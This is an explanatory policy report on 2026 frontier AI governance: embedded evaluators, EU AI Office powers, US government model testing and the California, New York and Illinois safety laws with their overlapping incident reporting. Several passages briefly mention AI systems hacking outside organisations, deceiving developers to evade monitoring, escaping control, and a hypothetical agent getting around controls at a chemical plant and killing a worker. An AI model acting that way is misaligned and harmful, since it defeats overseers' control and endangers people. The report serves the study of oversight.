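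In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety group, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Under these rules, an employee with concerns might well decide not to share them. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen over time.

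The evaluators METR, Apollo and Transluce do have one useful protection, because they can all say publicly when a company's restrictions have affected their conclusions. Transluce will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. State law has some influence here too. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before allowing OpenAI to restructure. Under the most important one, the new corporation's directors must consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when making safety decisions.

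Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because METR has too few people, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority beyond what Anthropic could take away. The objection about authority is the strongest, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and they can see documents that the bank would rather keep private. METR's openness about the redactions suggests that it is more independent than Gyges thinks, but it still has no power to stop anything.

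*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every three months, and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. Pilots that last six weeks or four months fall well short of continuous assessment. A law could give evaluators a right to enter AI companies and let officials read the unredacted reports. Anthropic has said it aims to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

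### What companies say they cannot do alone

People inside the companies have asked for laws that go further. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

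Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines what a law should contain. Leading developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block dangerous training. A developer that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

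The waiting period is the clearest example of a rule that a company cannot easily follow alone, because a developer that waits 90 days while its rivals don't may lose its lead. A law could make every developer it covers wait, but each would also need to know that the others were waiting. Amodei's September pledge described embedded evaluators as the key step in verifying this.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the normal result of regulation, because a few companies with a lot at stake will work harder to influence a rule than millions of people who each have little. The suspicion is reasonable here. Large companies can afford lawyers and evaluators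 more easily than small ones, and a government with the power to block training could use it to keep out newcomers.

The waiting period, however, would probably hurt the leading companies most. Suppose the leader needs four months to build each new generation of models and a rival needs six, so the leader moves 1.5 times as fast. If both must wait three more months per generation, they take seven and nine months, and the leader moves only about 1.3 times as fast. If the rule applied only to the strongest models, smaller developers would not have to wait. A company that only wanted to protect its position would be more likely to ask for expensive paperwork that every competitor had to complete.

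Whether a law serves the industry depends on its contents, and a self-interested company can still propose a good one. The plan is more worrying where it leaves important choices to the developers, such as who evaluates them and what the public may read. To counter regulatory capture, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and the right to take legal action when the regulator failed to. Under a similar rule for AI, a group with no financial stake in the companies could read the evidence behind METR's report and go to court if officials ignored it.

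## What the European Union and national governments each do

A law that lets officials enter AI companies and read unredacted reports has to specify whether those officials work for a US state, a national government or the European Union. The choice affects what they can demand and what they already know. Governments have never agreed on how to divide responsibility for advanced AI among themselves. The present division came about mostly because each government used the powers it already had.

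### Two principles for dividing the work

Subsidiarity, a binding principle of EU law, holds that a task belongs to the lowest level of government that can do it adequately. Outside the areas where only the Union may legislate, Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union lets the Union act only if member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and the Union can do better because of the scale or effects of the action. Lower levels of government usually know local conditions better, and a mistake in one country's rules does not apply across the whole Union.

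Subsidiarity can also justify moving a task from national governments to the EU. Suppose that testing a frontier model costs €10 million and prevents €1 million of expected harm in each of the 27 member states. No country would pay for the test by itself, and if all of them did, they would spend €270 million to prevent €27 million of harm. A common office could prevent the same harm with a single €10 million test. Inspecting the diagnostic software in a Lyon hospital can remain a national task, because nearly all the benefit stays in France and a French inspector can visit.

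An alternative principle gives each task to the level that has the power or information it requires. This principle agrees with subsidiarity about the hospital but often disagrees about frontier models, because power and information are in different places. Most of the leading developers are American, and American intelligence agencies probably know more than the European Commission about how hostile states would misuse a model. The EU has power over developers because they want to sell in its market, but it has little information of its own. Subsidiarity therefore suggests that the EU should test models sold throughout Europe, while assigning the task to whoever has the information suggests that the United States should.

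The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission therefore has less authority over national security, where secret intelligence matters most, than over other areas.

### The EU's duties for the most capable models

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 of the AI Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. These providers must track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware that holds it.

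A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the compute threshold. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the Commission may hear of a powerful model before training ends. This would be one of the few early warnings of AGI that any current law guarantees, but only if the developer intends to sell the model in Europe.

Article 55 leaves many details unspecified, including which tests to run and how much risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice supplies details in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

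Companies that sign get lighter supervision. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission's guidelines promise signatories more trust, while other providers can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. This is a fairly mild incentive, because signing also gives officials specific promises to compare with a company's conduct, and a company with good lawyers may prefer the extra questions.

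According to the law firm WSGR, providers generally have until August 2, 2027, to meet these duties for models they put on the market before August 2, 2025. The extra time matters little for the strongest models because developers replace them so often.

### What the AI Office can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. According to Christoph, the office can first require documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the provider must give the evaluators access, including to source code if the office requests it. The office can also evaluate a model after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the office.

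If an evaluation reveals a breach or a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to comply or reduce the risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. The Commission can negotiate first. If a provider promises, for example, to stop offering a feature that helps attackers, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the case. EU competition officials settle many cases this way.

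The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A startup with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined 15% of its turnover, while Christoph estimates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could owe more than €9 billion. California's $1 million maximum would hardly affect a company of that size.

These powers all depend on the European market. A recall would stop Europeans from using a model, but the model would keep running in American data centres, where someone could still steal it or it could escape its developer's control. A company that left Europe altogether would give up its European revenue, and the Commission would lose most of its right to ask what the company was building.

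### Staff and the first requests

A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. A day later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described the 38 additional posts as an expansion already in progress. The official's account is more specific and probably more accurate. The two teams and the new posts would total 110 people, fewer than the minimum of 160 that the think tank Pour Demain recommended for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

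METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, which gives a rough idea of what the AI Office's present staff could do. If the office studied a dozen developers once a year on each of the code's four risks, with the same effort per study, it would need about 29 full-time staff. That is three quarters of its safety team, not counting the work of answering complaints and investigating incidents. The office could manage this by hiring outside experts or by concentrating on the few strongest developers, as Chloé Touzet of SaferAI recommended to Soares.

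Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, explained the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models, whom Virkkunen did not name. Other developers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. The Commission asked how developers keep people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

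The question about theft may be the most useful, because public evidence is weakest on theft. A company that keeps its security measures out of published reports can still describe them to the Commission in confidence, so a legal duty to answer officials can provide information that published safety frameworks leave out.

The requests were also fairly gentle. A company that doesn't answer risks a fine only if the Commission sends another request. WSGR reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those fail. The Commission has been firmer in public. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier warning on September 11 that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. By October, the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic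 over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026).

### What the member states enforce

The European Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems, the products people use. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out the exceptions.

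| What officials are checking | Who enforces the rules |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A product that a company builds on its own general-purpose model | AI Office |
| An AI system integrated into a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| Most other AI products | National authorities |
| AI systems used by EU institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor |

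If a German company sells recruitment software that runs on an OpenAI model, the AI Office supervises the model and a German authority supervises the software. If OpenAI sold its own recruitment software, the AI Office would supervise both.

Each member state needs two kinds of authority. Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that a notifying authority appoints the independent bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale, while a market surveillance authority checks products after sale and can impose fines. Member states had to name these authorities by August 2, 2025. Seven months later, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states.

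The delay does less damage than it otherwise would because the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside certain regulated products. But bans on the most harmful uses already apply, and in a country without a working authority, nobody may be able to enforce them against a small local company whose product runs on someone else's model.

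The two levels also need each other. A national authority investigating recruitment software may trace a fault to the underlying model, but it has no right to question the developer about that model. Under Article 75 of the act, it can then ask the AI Office to obtain the information. The AI Office has no inspectors in workplaces and hospitals, so it depends on national authorities to notice many of the problems that a model causes there.

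This division works well when one company makes a model and thousands of others turn it into products. AGI might need much less adapting. If one system from one developer could do the work of an accountant, a recruiter and a nurse's assistant, most of the supervision would fall to the AI Office. Its staff would be far too small for this, and they would know much less about accounting, hiring and hospitals than national authorities do.

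### Testing by the US government

The US federal government has tested frontier models more than the AI Office has so far, but no general federal law requires developers to take part. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce's standards agency, NIST, does much of this testing under agreements with the five developers already mentioned. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported in May 2026 that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

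Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with weaker safeguards or none. A normal chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, so testers can't tell whether it could. They need to measure that ability because someone who stole the model could remove the refusals. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities and let experts from other parts of the government join in, so someone who knows how a particular weapon works can judge whether the model's advice is dangerous. The Commission would struggle to assemble the same expertise because in Europe the relevant secrets belong to national governments.

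All of this depends on developers' consent. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argues that the administration had no authority to make developers submit models for vetting, but that CAISI and the government's cybersecurity agency could offer them a voluntary route. When it appeared in early May, officials were already considering a stronger system. The administration had until then opposed such oversight, and Fortune (2026) attributed the change to concern about the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos.

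On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directing officials to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary framework, a company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners.

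This test can catch a small model with unusual hacking skill, which a compute threshold cannot. But it considers only hacking, so it could miss a model that is very good at deceiving its developers or at designing viruses that infect people. The test is also secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether it is any good.

### From voluntary access to de facto licensing

The June order expressly does not authorise mandatory licences for AI models. However, Conner (2026) described the practice as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare.

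In an earlier piece for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the government's actions together had the same effect as a licence, although no single step created one. His reason is that every developer had seen what could happen to a company that displeased the administration. Ten days after the order, the Department of Commerce used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. In July the government reportedly approved a general release.

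Conner infers OpenAI's motive from the order of events. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, to stay on good terms with a large customer or because it shared the concern. But Stratfor reports that OpenAI did not think this kind of government access process should become the long-term default, which suggests some reluctance. The description also has support beyond the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise".

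Conner's description fits the events of June and July well, except that a normal licensing system has published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. Officials finalised the framework in August, but CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that they had not released it. Developers therefore carry much of the burden of licensing without its usual protections. A president could also favour one company over another without anyone being able to prove it. Conner wants Congress to keep the power to hold back a dangerous model, but to make it temporary and subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

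The EU can order a model's withdrawal under a detailed statute, but providers don't need EU approval before release. The US government has no such statute, yet within a month it had delayed one company's model and removed two of another's.

### Britain, China, South Korea and Japan

Britain also tests models without having a general AI statute. Existing regulators apply their own laws to AI in areas such as medicine and finance, while the AI Security Institute tests frontier models if their developers agree. Britain therefore has some of the information that the EU wants but, unlike the EU, has little power to demand it.

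China has binding rules for AI services, including interim measures on generative AI and rules for labelling AI-generated content (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*). Under the interim measures, a company that offers the public a service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they would not cover a laboratory that built a very capable system for internal use.

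In October 2026 the Chinese government also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases. If the rules take effect, a foreign government might need Beijing's permission to test a restricted Chinese model on its own computers.

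South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's, to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country, which gives officials someone to question. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which will not influence a frontier developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

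Japan's AI law, which parliament passed in May 2025, has no penalties. The government can investigate harmful uses and advise companies, and companies have a duty to cooperate. The law relies on reputation, which probably has more effect on Japanese companies than on an American developer with few staff in Japan.

### European access to Mythos

The dispute over Mythos tested this division of labour in the spring of 2026. Anthropic built the model in the United States and chose which organisations could use it. European banks and power companies run much of the same software as American ones, so the flaws that Mythos could exploit affected Europe too, and EU officials wanted to examine the model.

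LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that, by early May, talks between the AI Office and Anthropic had not produced access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic had also declined to discuss the model's risks with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI used the opportunity to offer the Commission access to its own new model, and it began contacting member states directly. Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* reports that the Commission called its talks with Anthropic constructive but said they had not yet reached the stage of access.

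Part of the problem was that Anthropic's duties under the AI Act had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Regnier said in May that once it had those powers, the Commission would make sure it received access if needed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a similar model, to the public nearly eight weeks before that. Officials could no longer learn about the danger before everyone else, which was the main reason to want early access.

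Earlier powers might not have been enough, because the AI Act applies to models on the European market. A developer that shared a model only with a few American partners could argue that it had not put the model on that market. The AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, discussed Anthropic's commitments under the Code of Practice in relation to a future general release. The same problem would arise if a developer used AGI privately for months to do research or write software.

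Anthropic's agreement might not have been enough either. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a federal ban in June on foreigners' use of Fable 5, and Stratfor reports that the Department of Commerce later cleared the stronger Mythos 5 for a small set of government-approved organisations. Conner lists it as an open question whether the secret American framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, European officials could have a legal right to inspect a model that its developer is not allowed to show them.

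It is uncertain how much the lack of access harmed Europe. Hans de Vries, a former member of the cybersecurity agency's management board, told the European Parliament that companies were already successfully using weaker models to find and repair flaws. Despina Spanou, a Commission official, urged countries to get on with basic security. Only 21 of the 27 member states had passed national laws to carry out NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, according to LaCasse, though the other six did not need anyone's permission to do so.

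Finding the danger therefore depended on an American company and, increasingly, on the American government, while European governments and the companies that run the software were responsible for much of the defence against it. Subsidiarity works well for the defence, because a national agency can inspect a power company and help it repair its systems. Discovering what a new model can do depends more on where the information is held.

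### What each authority can do without the others

| Task | Who can do it now | Whose cooperation they need |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and incident reports from companies that sell models in Europe | AI Office | Nobody's, although the developer must answer honestly |
| Remove a model from the European market | European Commission | Nobody's, but the model stays available elsewhere |
| Check AI products in workplaces and hospitals | EU member states | The AI Office's, for information about the underlying model |
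| Test an American model before release | CAISI and other US agencies | The developer's, in law if not always in practice |
| Test an American model in Europe before release | AI Office | The developer's and possibly the US government's |
| Judge how a hostile state might use a model | National intelligence agencies | Allied agencies', where their own knowledge runs out |
| Stop a model in the data centre where it runs | The government of that country | The operator's, or a court's if the operator refuses |

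Europe depends on the United States to test models early and to stop a model at its source. The United States also depends on Europe, though less, because a rule that applies only in America does not bind a developer such as Mistral when it sells in Europe, and because European authorities will see many harmful uses that American authorities never learn about.

Testing methods are probably the easiest thing to share. Christoph points to an international network, whose members include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, that is developing common ways to evaluate models and document the results. A common method would let the AI Office interpret an American test without repeating it. The US government would still have to send the results, and it may want to keep them secret, even from allies, if a model has dangerous hacking capabilities.

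## When several laws cover the same developer

Sharing test results would save regulators from repeating one another's work, but developers also face duplicate work when laws overlap, meaning that two or more apply to the same conduct of the same developer. Overlap is about to increase in the United States, where California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois follow on January 1, 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that these laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world". A developer that also sells in Europe has duties under EU law.

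### Three kinds of overlap

Some overlapping duties are identical. California, New York and Illinois all forbid frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that tells the truth complies with all three laws, so the extra laws add almost no burden. If a large developer lies, three attorneys general can sue it instead of one.

Other duties are similar but differ in detail. All three states require developers to report serious incidents, but California allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. A company's lawyers have to track each difference, and even specialists get them wrong. CSIS mistakenly gives Illinois a 15-day deadline. Omaar wrongly states that New York's law includes whistleblower protections in *New York’s AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation*, a commentary for the Center for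 Data Innovation.

Duties can also build on each other. From 2028, Illinois will require an outside auditor to check every year whether a large developer has followed its safety framework. If the developer uses the same framework everywhere, the auditor's findings can also help California and New York enforce it. Those two states can each fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. Suppose officials would discover a violation 10% of the time without an audit and 50% of the time with one. The audit and the fines are then complements in the strict sense, because the audit raises the most a developer should expect to pay the two states for a first violation from $200,000 to $1 million.

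### What the states and the EU require

California's law mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and risk summaries. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must also send, normally every three months, the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. New York and Illinois copied this duty, which would apply even if a large developer kept an AGI entirely for its own use.

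New York adds an oversight office and faster reporting. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to change it. The amendments she signed in March 2026 aligned the act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, puts the office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. A large developer must file a statement identifying its main owners before it operates a frontier model in New York, and the penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day. It must also pay a share of the office's costs.

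Illinois adds an audit requirement through SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

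METR notes that these auditors check whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, not whether its models are safe. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass every year. The EU code requires outside evaluators to test the model itself, with exceptions. METR reports that the code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days before release, and that developers should have their most capable models tested again at least every six months.

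| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits a year later | August 2, 2025; enforceable a year later |
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Over 10^25, or designation by the Commission |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | Over $500 million | Same | Same | None |
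| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | Developer discloses whether it used one | Same | Annual audit of procedure | Tests of the model, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

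### Which models and which dangers

The states' revenue test applies only to the heavier duties (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). A startup that trains a frontier model but earns little must still report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses. It does not have to write a safety framework.

Revenue is an odd test for AGI because a company could raise $20 billion from investors, build AGI and use it only for its own research, without selling anything. The states would not treat that company as a large developer, however capable its system was. The EU has no revenue test, but its duties would not apply either unless the company put the model on the European market.

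The states and the EU code list similar dangers. The states include all of the code's risks except harmful manipulation, and they add murder, assault, extortion and theft by an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight. They count cyberattacks only when the AI system acts without such oversight, so an attack in which a criminal directs each step and the model only helps seems to fall outside their definition. The EU code covers cyber offence more broadly.

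New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a catastrophic risk, including its thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. The EU has no comparable thresholds. CSIS finds that the EU's definition of a serious incident extends to disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and environmental harm.

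The EU code and the state laws each require some reports that the other does not. If thieves copy a model and nobody is hurt, a developer that has signed the EU code must report the theft within five days. The states count theft of a model as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. But they require a report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and this materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no harm follows. In METR's summary, the EU deadlines all concern actual disruptions, breaches or harms. A developer covered by both must therefore warn officials earlier than either set of rules alone would require.

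CSIS sees the same pattern in its comparison of nine frameworks, which include bills that never became law. The frameworks largely agree on how to govern a model but disagree much more about what to govern. All except Anthropic's proposal call for security measures as well as a published framework. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have placed duties on operators of computing clusters as well as developers. A Michigan bill would apply to a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million on its models over the previous year, so it could cover a cheap but powerful model that the other states' laws do not.

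Even on methods, the agreement has limits. California's legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York's legislators also removed it from their bill, but Illinois kept its version. The measures that all the frameworks share are therefore the ones that met the least resistance, not necessarily the most effective ones.

### A coordinated set or the same work three times

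*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), a commentary from the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, says the three state laws appear to be an "intentionally coordinated set". In this account, California's law provides transparency, New York's provides incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois's provides audits. Because the laws share the same scope and definitions, they form one coherent regime.

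The states don't divide the work this neatly, because all three laws require a published framework and incident reports. The history also looks more like copying than planning. CSIS reports that important state legislators coordinated their work, but New York's original bill went considerably further than California's law, and the final version moved closer to it. CSIS suggests that California's SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" once it became law, because it gave legislators elsewhere a less controversial model to follow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) likewise describes Illinois as the third state to use the same basic template, with additions of its own. The audit is the best evidence for coordination, since it makes duties in the other states easier to enforce.

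Omaar thinks New York's changes to the Californian model have made things worse. Meeting one state's requirements does not satisfy the other's, so developers must file similar documents twice. They must also pay fees in New York that California doesn't charge, and disclose their owners to one state but not the other. Omaar calls the result a "compliance tax" that moves money from safety research to administration.

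The complaint about process is accurate, since the New York and Illinois acts both expressly make their duties cumulative with those under other laws. Omaar's further argument, that either California's rule is inadequate or New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is unnecessary, is less convincing. Nobody yet knows which deadline works better, and a government might reasonably want both a quick report, which can help officials contain an accident, and a later one, which is more likely to identify the cause correctly.

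Omaar also worries that states are turning provisional judgments into laws that are hard to change. New York partly addresses this by letting its regulator write new rules without waiting for the legislature. But the timing supports Omaar's worry, because Hochul signed the RAISE Act before SB 53 took effect, so New York could not have learned from how California's law worked in practice.

### One accident and five offices

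Suppose an American developer sells an AI agent that runs part of a chemical plant in Germany. The agent gets around the developer's controls and a worker dies. On the morning of Monday, March 1, 2027, the developer's engineers find records that give them good reason to believe the agent was responsible. This is a critical safety incident in all three states, because their definitions cover loss of control that causes a death, wherever it happens. The developer must report to five offices, with every deadline counted here from that morning.

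| Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|
| March 4 | New York's oversight office |
| March 4 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| March 4 | Illinois Attorney General |
| March 11 | EU AI Office |
| March 16 | California Office of Emergency Services |

The deadlines may not all start on the same day. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In California, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. A cautious lawyer would count from March 1, but a company that confirmed the cause a week later might argue that it discovered the incident only then.

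If the agent is still running other plants and people are in imminent danger, the developer must also alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. All three states word this duty almost identically, so one call to the right emergency service would probably satisfy all three laws.

The written reports overlap only in part. The states require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain description, so the developer could send nearly the same page to all four American offices by March 4. The EU code requires much more, including the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures. The developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then submit a final report within 60 days.

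Sending the same one-page report to five offices takes little extra work, but answering their follow-up questions could take much more. If each office wants two one-hour calls with the same three engineers in the first week, the calls take a combined 30 hours of the engineers' time. Those engineers may be the only people who can work out whether the other plants are safe. In return, five offices have a chance to notice something the developer missed, although each may assume that another is handling the case.

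### Ways to reduce the duplication

The simplest remedy is for governments to use common definitions, as the three states mostly do. A developer can then decide once whether a model is covered and whether an event is an incident. The drawback is that a mistake in the definition appears in every law. Common definitions can also diverge over time. California's Department of Technology must align its yearly recommendations with a federal definition where that fits the act's purposes, but New York and Illinois legislators need not follow those recommendations. Agreement between the states and the EU would be harder, because either the states would have to add dangers such as manipulation or the EU would have to drop them.

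Another remedy is equivalence, in which one authority accepts compliance with another's rules as compliance with its own. All three states have provided for this, but only for compliance with federal rules.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a federal rule can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act |
| Must officials accept a rule that qualifies? | No | No | Yes |
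| Condition beyond similar or stricter reporting | Rule aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk | Same aim, and the developer sends New York copies of its reports | Comparable protection and independent audits |

A developer that chose this route would avoid a second set of requirements, but in each state, breaking the federal rule would also break state law, so the state could penalise the developer even if federal officials did nothing. New York would give up the least oversight, because its own office would still see every report. Congress has not passed a reporting law that would qualify, so these provisions do not yet spare developers any duplicate reporting. None of the three states accepts a report made to another state as a substitute for one made to it.

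A separate Illinois bill from February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would go much further. A developer could meet its requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The developer would then be liable for critical harms only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Accepting compliance with EU rules would remove some duplication, but limiting liability would make it a weaker deterrent.

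Europe allows something close to partial equivalence for companies that have not signed the EU code. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes Commission guidelines that suggest a gap analysis, which compares the company's own measures with those in the code. A developer could list what it already does for California and explain how it covers the rest. The AI Office would still have to judge each company's comparison separately, which takes more staff time than accepting a whole foreign law.

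Governments could also create a single reporting point that forwards each report to every authority entitled to see it. In the German example, the developer would file once by March 4 and add the European details later. This would save the most work in an emergency, but if the reporting point failed or its staff misjudged a report, all five offices might hear late. It would also attract spies, because it would hold descriptions of weaknesses in many companies' models. State law is another obstacle, because the California and Illinois laws list their own legislatures, governors and state agencies and the federal government as recipients, but not other states or the EU. New York's office may pass reports to other governmental entities in general. A common form that developers send to each office separately would avoid most of these problems and still save some time.

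Companies can reduce the differences by following the strictest rule everywhere. The GW commentary predicts that many will, just as global companies applied the EU's data protection law worldwide to avoid running separate systems. A developer could adopt the 72-hour deadline for every American report and the EU code's standards for every risk assessment. But no single law is the strictest on everything. New York and Illinois require faster reports of a death than the EU does, while only the EU sets a two-day deadline for reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A company would have to combine rules from several laws, and it would still have to submit separate filings and pay separate fees in each state. The strictest legislature's rules would also affect how companies treat people in places whose voters had no say in them.

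### Lost experiments and unknown costs

All these remedies make it harder to compare different rules. CSIS values the states as test beds whose experience could inform a federal law. But two of the three laws are not yet in force, so the states' experiments have so far mostly shown which proposals can pass a legislature. Even after January, it will be hard to compare the laws' effects on safety because the same few developers fall under all three. If Illinois's audits make a company more careful, its users in California will benefit too, and comparing accident rates in the two states would show no difference.

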